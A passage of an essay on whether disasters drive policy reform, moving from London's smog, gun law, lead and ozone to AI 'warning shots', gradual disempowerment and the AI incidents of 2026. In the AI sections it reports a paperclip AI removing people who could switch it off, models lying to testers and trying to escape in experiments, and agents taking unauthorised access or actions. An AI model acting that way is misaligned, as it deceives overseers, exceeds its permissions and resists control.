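| Ozone layer | An alarming discovery, but no visible deaths | Yes, from 1987 |
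| Antibiotic resistance | No | Little so far |

### London's smog

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. About 945 Londoners had died the week before, which was normal for winter. According to House of Lords figures quoted in Farran's *The Great London Smog of 1952*, 2,484 died the next week and 1,523 the week after. Newspapers at first covered crime, transport and cancelled sport, because nobody estimated the deaths until weeks later. The official toll was about 4,000, and more recent research suggests around 12,000.

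The government was in no hurry to act. In January 1953 the housing minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that it would be foolish to disregard "broad economic considerations", according to its official record, Hansard (1953). The health minister complained that people talked as if fog had begun when he took office. In a memorandum that November, Macmillan wrote, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy".

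Campaigners were much better prepared. Mosley, in *Clearing the air*, traces anti-smoke societies back to the 1840s. In 1936 Charles Gandy, who chaired the National Smoke Abatement Society, had proposed smokeless zones, where nobody could burn ordinary coal. Public pressure led the government to appoint a committee under the industrialist Hugh Beaver in July 1953, and the committee adopted Gandy's idea. When ministers hesitated, Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative member of parliament, introduced a bill he had drafted with the society's support. The government, which had a small majority, then introduced its own weaker bill, which became the Clean Air Act in July 1956.

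The smog was a sudden episode of a slow-building catastrophe. Around 1900, bronchitis killed between 50,000 and 70,000 people a year in England, and the laws did little about smoke. Most people put up with the smoke, and many were fond of their coal fires. The Beaver Committee used the attention the smog attracted to point out that smoke killed people every year.

The Act worked slowly. It allowed but did not require councils to create smoke control areas. Households got grants for 70% of the cost of new heating appliances, but smokeless fuel ran short, and mining towns resisted because miners received coal as part of their pay. The committee had expected the job to take ten to fifteen years, but by 1970 only twelve councils had finished, and Greater Manchester took until 1990. In 1962 another smog killed about 700 Londoners, and in 1968 Parliament passed a second Act to force slow councils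 to produce plans.

The Act may also get too much credit. Smoke in London had been falling for decades before 1956, as Andris Auliciems and Ian Burton pointed out in 1973, and North Sea gas later gave households a cleaner fuel that was easier to use. Britain would probably have cleaned its air without the smog, but later.

### American gun law

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting drew wide public attention, and senators proposed requiring background checks on more gun sales, which polls found most Americans supported. PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) reports that the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the proposal in April 2013, short of the 60 votes it needed to advance. A ban on assault weapons failed the same day.

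Several states with Democratic majorities, including New York and Connecticut, passed stricter laws within months. So the same shock led to reform where supporters already controlled the legislature, but not where opponents could block it.

Congress acted nine years later, after gunmen killed ten Black shoppers in Buffalo, New York, and 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022. A month after the shootings, Congress passed what Fram (2022), in *Congress has just passed the most significant gun violence bill in decades*, describes as a measured compromise. The law lengthened background checks on buyers under 21, barred more domestic abusers from buying guns and helped states take weapons from people whom courts judge dangerous. Most of its $13 billion went to mental health and schools. It did not ban assault weapons. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it, only two of whom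 faced re-election that year.

The earlier failure may have helped. The campaign group Moms Demand Action began the day after the Sandy Hook shooting, and the economist Christopher Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control supporters were now ready to promote specific policies whenever the issue made news. But the National Rifle Association, their main opponent, had weakened by 2022 after years of legal and financial trouble, so the growth of gun-control groups is only one possible reason.

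### Reform without a shock

The shock over leaded petrol came half a century too early to bring lasting reform. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, several places banned the petrol, and the makers stopped selling it for a time. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The committee had looked for signs of poisoning in people like drivers and garage workers, so it would not have detected slight harm to millions of children.

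No disaster prompted the United States to start cutting lead in petrol in the 1970s. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner cars. Manufacturers met the standards with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effect on health. The Environmental Protection Agency separately began to limit lead because of the health risk. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits, but blood tests had by then shown that lead in Americans' blood fell as lead in petrol did, and the agency tightened the limits instead. Average blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

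Most of the people harmed by lead never knew it, but this reform needed little public alarm because an agency already had the power to act, drivers could buy a substitute for a few cents more, and a cheap test could measure the harm.

Smoking was harder to reduce because smokers enjoy it and are often addicted to it. British and American researchers published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, endorsed that conclusion in a 1964 report. Congress required warning labels the next year and banned broadcast advertising from 1971. Governments later raised taxes, restricted smoking indoors and sued the manufacturers. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023.

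The 1964 Surgeon General's report on smoking came closest to being a shock. It was front-page news, and cigarette consumption per adult never returned to its 1963 peak. But nobody died in the event itself, and it happened because health organisations had asked President Kennedy for an inquiry. Unlike an earthquake, a report is an event that campaigners can sometimes bring about.

Evidence about second-hand smoke in the 1980s also changed the politics. Non-smokers had little personal reason to fight the tobacco industry until they learned that smoke in offices and restaurants threatened them too. Since most adults did not smoke, a majority now stood to gain from new rules. Reform is possible without a shock, but it can be very slow. More than 50 years passed between the evidence of 1950 and the first national bans on smoking in workplaces and bars, and smoking killed tens of millions of people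 in that time.

### What saved the ozone layer?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, seemingly safe chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the press soon called a hole.

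When talks on the Montreal Protocol began, success looked unlikely, according to Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator. But in September 1987 governments signed the treaty, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Countries have since cut the chemicals it covers by almost 100%, and 197 have joined it (Jehn 2026).

One explanation for the treaty is that the ozone hole was vivid. It became a worldwide sensation, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes rumours of blind sheep and fears of skin cancer. Legal Planet (2019) doubts that the prospect of cancer deaths produced the treaty, since most of them lay in the future, as most climate deaths do. But it acknowledges that cancer felt more real, because almost everyone in a rich country knows somebody who has died of it.

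Others emphasise the economics. Only 38 companies made CFCs. "You can put them all in one room", the former Dutch environment minister Pieter Winsemius said in a 1988 article that a reader quotes on Pielke's blog. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the market. It had patented a way to make a leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty, according to Dialogue Earth. A ban on CFCs would create a market for products that DuPont was well placed to sell.

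Sunstein (*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007) argues that the United States led on ozone because the treaty was a bargain for Americans. The government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. The United States was like the hotel in the smoky valley, whose own share of the benefit was large enough to justify the cost.

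Countries with less at stake might still have left the work to others. The treaty therefore restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and the International Science Council credits this with avoiding the free-rider problem. The treaty also gave poorer countries extra time to comply and, from 1990, money. By 2010 all 142 developing countries in the treaty had phased out CFCs.

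The order of events helps separate these explanations. The United States had banned most CFC sprays before anyone knew of the hole, so people could act on the danger without it. When governments signed the treaty in 1987, scientists still had no proof of what had caused the hole. Proof came in March 1988, and governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty, according to Benedick. DuPont promised the same month to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production instead of halving it. The hole probably sped up the first agreement, and proof of its cause led governments to make it much stronger.

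Cheap substitutes helped bring about the treaty, but they were also partly a result of political pressure. DuPont cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again.

A later agreement suggests that the treaty's design matters even without a vivid danger like the ozone hole. Some of the substitutes, called HFCs, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them by more than 80% over about 30 years. The treaty already had a fund and trade rules, and companies had alternatives to sell. Fossil fuels are far harder to cut, since many large companies earn nearly all their money from them.

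### Counting the shocks that changed nothing

Researchers can better judge whether disasters lead to reform by listing disasters first and then checking what followed each one. People who study reform tend instead to start from famous reforms and look back for causes. They find the smog behind the Clean Air Act and the Exxon Valdez behind the Oil Pollution Act, and conclude that disasters produce reform, because their sample leaves out the disasters that changed nothing.

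*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters were followed by policy progress in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 goals for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared how much each country's average rating rose between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how many disasters the country had suffered in the first period and how severe they were, relative to its own past.

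Most countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters reported no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their usual level, Japan mostly from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the study, while Japan reported none.

Self-reported progress is a crude measure. Officials who learn from a disaster how unprepared they were may lower their own rating even while they pass better laws. The study also covers too short a time to include reforms like the Clean Air Act, which took more than three years to pass. The study is good evidence that disasters don't reliably lead to better policy within a few years, but a few of them may still matter a great deal.

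Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, examined the votes of 1,864 state legislators in six American states between 2011 and 2022. They scored each legislator's position on guns and checked whether it changed after a mass shooting in the legislator's district. Across 28 shootings, they found no detectable change on average. In California, the estimated shift was −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the margin of error rules out an average shift of more than about 0.15 in either direction.

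In interviews, however, most California legislators whose districts had suffered shootings said they had responded by proposing or supporting new laws. They may remember doing more than they did, or they may have acted in ways that a voting score doesn't measure. One Republican said party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in the next campaign.

Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in 2020 that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in a state by about 15% over the following year. But in states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 75%, while Democratic legislatures passed no more gun laws than usual. A shock can help whichever side holds power change the law, even if the victims' supporters are on the other side.

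### How long memories last

After a flood, Americans buy flood insurance and then gradually let it lapse. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance policies across the United States from 1980 to 2007. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by about 9% at its peak. The increase then shrank every year, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect it. Price can't explain the pattern, because the government sets it and a flood hardly changes it.

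Most of these towns had decades of flood records, so one more flood added little to what residents could have looked up about their risk. Television seems to have mattered as well. People in dry communities that shared local stations with a flooded one bought about a third as much extra insurance as people in the flooded community, whether or not the two places had similar flood histories.

Some of the decline in insurance may come from people moving away rather than forgetting the flood. Insurance fell back faster in places with growing populations, where more residents would have arrived after the flood. People also typically kept a new policy for only two to four years, according to *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012).

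Communities seem to forget a disaster within about two generations. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. In the 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements higher above the water. In the next 25 years they went back to building about as low as before. The researchers suggest that the memory lasted only as long as there were witnesses to pass it on.

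That evidence is weaker than it first looks. New settlements also moved uphill in the comparison area outside the Vltava river region, and by more than inside it. The share of new settlements in flood zones did not clearly change after floods. News of a flood may have spread, but something else, such as a shortage of land by the river, could also have pushed people uphill.

Since memory fades, reforms last longer when they don't depend on it. Gallagher suggests insurance contracts that run for several years or renew automatically. Swedes who signed up for monthly donations after seeing Alan Kurdi's photograph similarly kept giving. Downs argued that agencies politicians create at the peak of the issue-attention cycle usually survive. Britain's smoke control areas are still in force, although few people now remember the smog.

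### Hasty and misdirected laws

Durable laws can do harm as well as good if legislators write them in a panic. Nohrstedt and colleagues note that pressure to "do something" can lead politicians to take hasty and disproportionate measures. A clear example is American security policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the September 11 attacks. They assumed that the new measures prevented 45% of the damage that terrorists would otherwise have done. On that assumption, the threat of one attack causing $100 million of damage, such as a car bomb in a busy square, would justify $45 million of spending. The full $75 billion would be justified only if there would otherwise be about 1,667 such attacks every year,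 or more than four a day.

By the same arithmetic, an attack that did $200 billion of damage, roughly the scale of 11 September, would justify $90 billion. The spending would then be worthwhile if the country faced one nearly every year, which still seems far too many. Defenders can answer that security deters attacks nobody hears about, just as levees look useless when they prevent floods. They can also argue that a nuclear attack could do far more damage. But the argument from unseen benefits would justify almost any budget, and Mueller and Stewart found large differences between measures. They estimated that strengthening cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while armed marshals on flights cost about $180 million.

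The new priorities also drew attention away from other dangers. In 2003 the government moved FEMA, the disaster agency, into a new Department of Homeland Security whose main concern was terrorism. Many critics partly blamed this change for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina two years later.

A proposal that already exists when disaster strikes may have little to do with the disaster's cause. The Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks. The government could act so fast because officials had wanted many of those powers for years. Gandy's proposal for smokeless zones also predated the disaster, but smoke did kill Londoners in 1952. The Republican legislator whom Chen and Kappelman interviewed accused Democrats of using a shooting to pass laws that would not have prevented it.

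One safeguard is an expiry date, which makes legislators vote again once people are calmer. Congress put one on many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, but it renewed most of them in 2006. The government had used one of these powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation. The power expired in June 2015, almost 14 years after the September 11 attacks, and Congress restored it the next day without the bulk collection.

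## Does public reaction to AI risk depend on a dramatic incident?

Many people who want stricter rules for artificial intelligence expect governments to act only after something goes wrong. Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a limited incident that could alert people to a larger danger. Whether a warning shot would help depends partly on whether the larger danger would arrive suddenly or build up over years.

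### Two kinds of AI catastrophe

In the best-known scenario, a company builds an AI system that outperforms people at almost everything, and the system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might get rid of people because they could switch it off. Humanity would lose control quickly, perhaps with little warning.

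Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" kind of catastrophe and contrasts it with an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses weaken institutions over time, until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to the boiling frog fable. It also closely resembles a predictable surprise, which builds slowly and ends suddenly.

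*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no final shock or rebellious machine. Workers' pay equals about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending about 70%. Companies therefore have to serve people, and governments need people's taxes and labour. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

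People might not object to gradually losing control of the economy, because for a long time they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", in which living standards hold up and the economy grows while people control a shrinking share of it. Those who did object would face companies with more and more money to spend on influencing politics and public opinion.

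This would be a slow-building catastrophe with almost every feature that weakens public reaction, including no clear start and no single culprit. People would also gradually lose the power to respond, whereas Londoners who had breathed coal smoke for a century could still vote for a Clean Air Act.

### What a warning shot could do

The hopeful case is that governments, though bad at regulating abstract future dangers, are better at responding to failures that have already happened. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, measures that look politically impossible now, such as a pause in AI development, may become open to discussion after a concrete incident.

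*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but the launch made them care, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik is an awkward example for people who want AI companies to slow down, though, because the shock made Americans race harder.

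*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions an incident would have to meet to produce restraint. It would have to happen early enough, come suddenly and unexpectedly, shock people, be blamed on AI, and turn people against further development. A workable policy would also have to be ready. The table compares three possible incidents on four of these conditions.

| Condition | Pandemic that someone created with AI's help | Cyberattack on vital services | Armed robots used against people |
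|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks people | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life | Yes |
| Comes suddenly | Yes | Doubtful, as attacks have been growing for years | Doubtful, as armies and police adopt them step by step |
| People blame AI | Doubtful, as the origin may stay unknown | Probably | They may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful, as AI would help find treatments | Doubtful, as defenders use AI too | Doubtful, as robots spare soldiers' lives |

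Public reaction to a cyberattack depends less on its technical seriousness than on the disruption it causes. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol.

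A further objection is that the most dangerous systems would give no warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and companies could say that a smarter one would fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models had already lied to testers and tried to escape in laboratory experiments, and that hardly anyone reacted. Each new attempt may seem unremarkable as people's baseline for machine behaviour shifts.

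Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as a precedent. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Even the possibility might have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was continuing in most of the world. A shock can also produce a strong response to the wrong target, as when the United States invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if people in government already wanted one.

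The history of focusing events and policy windows offers much the same lesson. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people need to understand the danger beforehand, or they won't see an incident as a sign of anything larger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building an "off switch", the legal and technical means to monitor advanced AI chips and halt development, so that it is ready if political will appears.

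A disaster may not be necessary to prompt a reaction to AI risk. *Warning shots* argues that AI differs from most dangers because it threatens politicians' own lives, and that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. They did, but they mostly responded by building the bomb. Leaders who understand a danger can still fear a rival more, and by the mid-1980s the two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads between them.

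### When the cost of disaster cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2025) uses a model to conclude that a warning shot alone will not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can.

Suppose two countries can each release such a system. The winner gets a prize worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and releasing the system costs 10. The system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it isn't, each country loses 200 in the disaster, whichever of them caused it.

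A country that goes first can expect 50 from the prize, minus 100 for the risk of disaster and 10 for the cost, or −60. A country that lets its rival go first can expect −100, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Both results are terrible, but going first is better by 40.

Now make the disaster ten times worse. Going first yields −960 and following yields −1,000, so going first is still better by 40. If V is the prize, I the cost of release, p the chance that the system is safe and D the cost of disaster, the gain from going first is:

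[pV − (1 − p)D − I] − [−(1 − p)D] = pV − I

The disaster term appears in both brackets and cancels out, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". Going first beats following whenever the prize is worth more than I/p, or 20 in this example. But the release has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − p)D)/p, or 220. In the range between those two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each country rushes to release a system that it expects to do more harm than good. When the disaster is ten times worse, the upper limit rises to 2,020, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

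Nuclear deterrence works differently from Tan's race, in which waiting gives no protection. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more attractive it is to wait.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that two equally matched competitors care only about average outcomes, that the loser gets almost nothing, and that the disaster hurts both equally. Most importantly, it depends on each competitor taking it for granted that the other will go ahead. If both countries in the example waited, each would get 0 instead of −60.

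Tan notes that a 2025 study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a more hopeful result. They modelled the period before a race begins, when each side can still choose to cooperate. If the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first, restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. This resembles the collective-risk game, in which a player who trusts the others to pay does best by paying too. A frightening incident could therefore help if it convinced each side that the other was also frightened.

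Tan also assumes that people learn from a warning shot how bad a disaster would be. They might instead learn how likely one is, and a change in that belief doesn't cancel out. If an accident cut the perceived chance of safety in the example from 50% to 5%, the expected prize would be 5, less than the cost of release, and neither country would want to go first. The change has to be large, though, because at 20% they would still race.

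A shock could even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a country believes its system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. The ten-point difference makes going first worth an extra 20 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and an extra 200 if it would mean a loss of 2,000. A country that comes to fear a worse disaster therefore has more reason to win. Tan cites AI executives who have justified joining the race by saying they would be more careful than their competitors.

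Tan thinks an incident helps if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could make developers deposit money and forfeit it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate, or require the winner to share the prize. In the model, a penalty of twice the disaster's cost to each side makes competitors as cautious as society would want. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still make a rushed release less attractive.

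### Would people resist along the way?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out politics. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation. Jedlička thinks they neglect feedback in the other direction, in which people see what is happening, organise and fight back.

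English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. Jedlička expects today's resistance to grow, because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects them to clash with people who defend AI because they depend on AI companies for their income or have become attached to AI companions, with different results in different countries.

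Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology reaches any particular threshold, since people act on what they believe is coming. A prediction of disaster could even alarm enough people to prevent the disaster.

Jedlička is probably right that people won't drift passively into powerlessness. But resistance can fail, as it mostly did for the machine-breakers. Screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Resistance may therefore have to succeed while employers and governments still depend on human work. Jedlička accepts that the outcome is uncertain, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios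 for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

### Fear of extinction and fear of everything else

Some critics worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 article, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms". In three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits.

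Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This fits the evidence that the pandemic took attention away from climate change without making people less worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry just after people read a few headlines, so they can't rule out that extinction stories take newspaper space or parliamentary time from other problems.

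Worry about AI has also grown without a disaster. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022. That share rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and was 50% in 2025. The release of ChatGPT was sudden and widely known but not a catastrophe, so a dramatic event may raise concern without hurting many people.

Public concern about AI did not make it a political priority. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development, yet hardly anyone named AI as the country's most important problem when Gallup asked. These polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show how the public reacted. *Warning shots* describes concern as rising very fast in 2026, but that is one writer's impression.

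### Laws before the incident

California and New York passed AI safety laws without waiting for a dramatic incident. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027.

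Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois legislators normally finish their main session in May, so they probably passed the bill before that summer's best-known incident.

These laws are evidence that officials can act on expert warnings, though the laws mostly require companies to disclose and check what they do. None of them stops a company from building a more powerful system. The sponsors also worked for several years and faced one veto before the laws passed.

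### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The breach was sudden and clearly caused by AI, but it did not disrupt most people's lives.

Within the month, members of both parties in the House of Representatives had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make leading firms build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In September, according to the California State Senate, the sponsors of the three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" and asked companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development.

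At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, a simple version of the liability that Tan recommends. Even with a recent incident in front of them, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Passing a bill is also much harder than proposing one, as gun-control supporters learned after Sandy Hook.

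More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also responded by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help create the means to slow development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Fortune (2026) reports that the incidents prompted the statement. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

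Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its model Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The incidents were ambiguous in the way sceptics had predicted, because the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards. One reader had suggested, in reply to Soares's 2022 post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, that a shock might make companies more careful even if governments did nothing. Anthropic's pause fits that suggestion fairly well.

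On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay. That makes it a rare case of a company slowing down without an immediate shock, although the summer's incidents had probably made the decision easier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

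The clearest public reaction came on 3 November, when Americans voted against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on the subject in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

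Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. They were resisting gradual effects of AI with no disaster to alarm them, much as Jedlička would expect. But a data centre has an address, an owner and harms that neighbours can see, and each ballot was about little else. Gradual disempowerment would be far harder to put to a vote. Local votes also have limited reach, because a company that loses in one town can often build in another.
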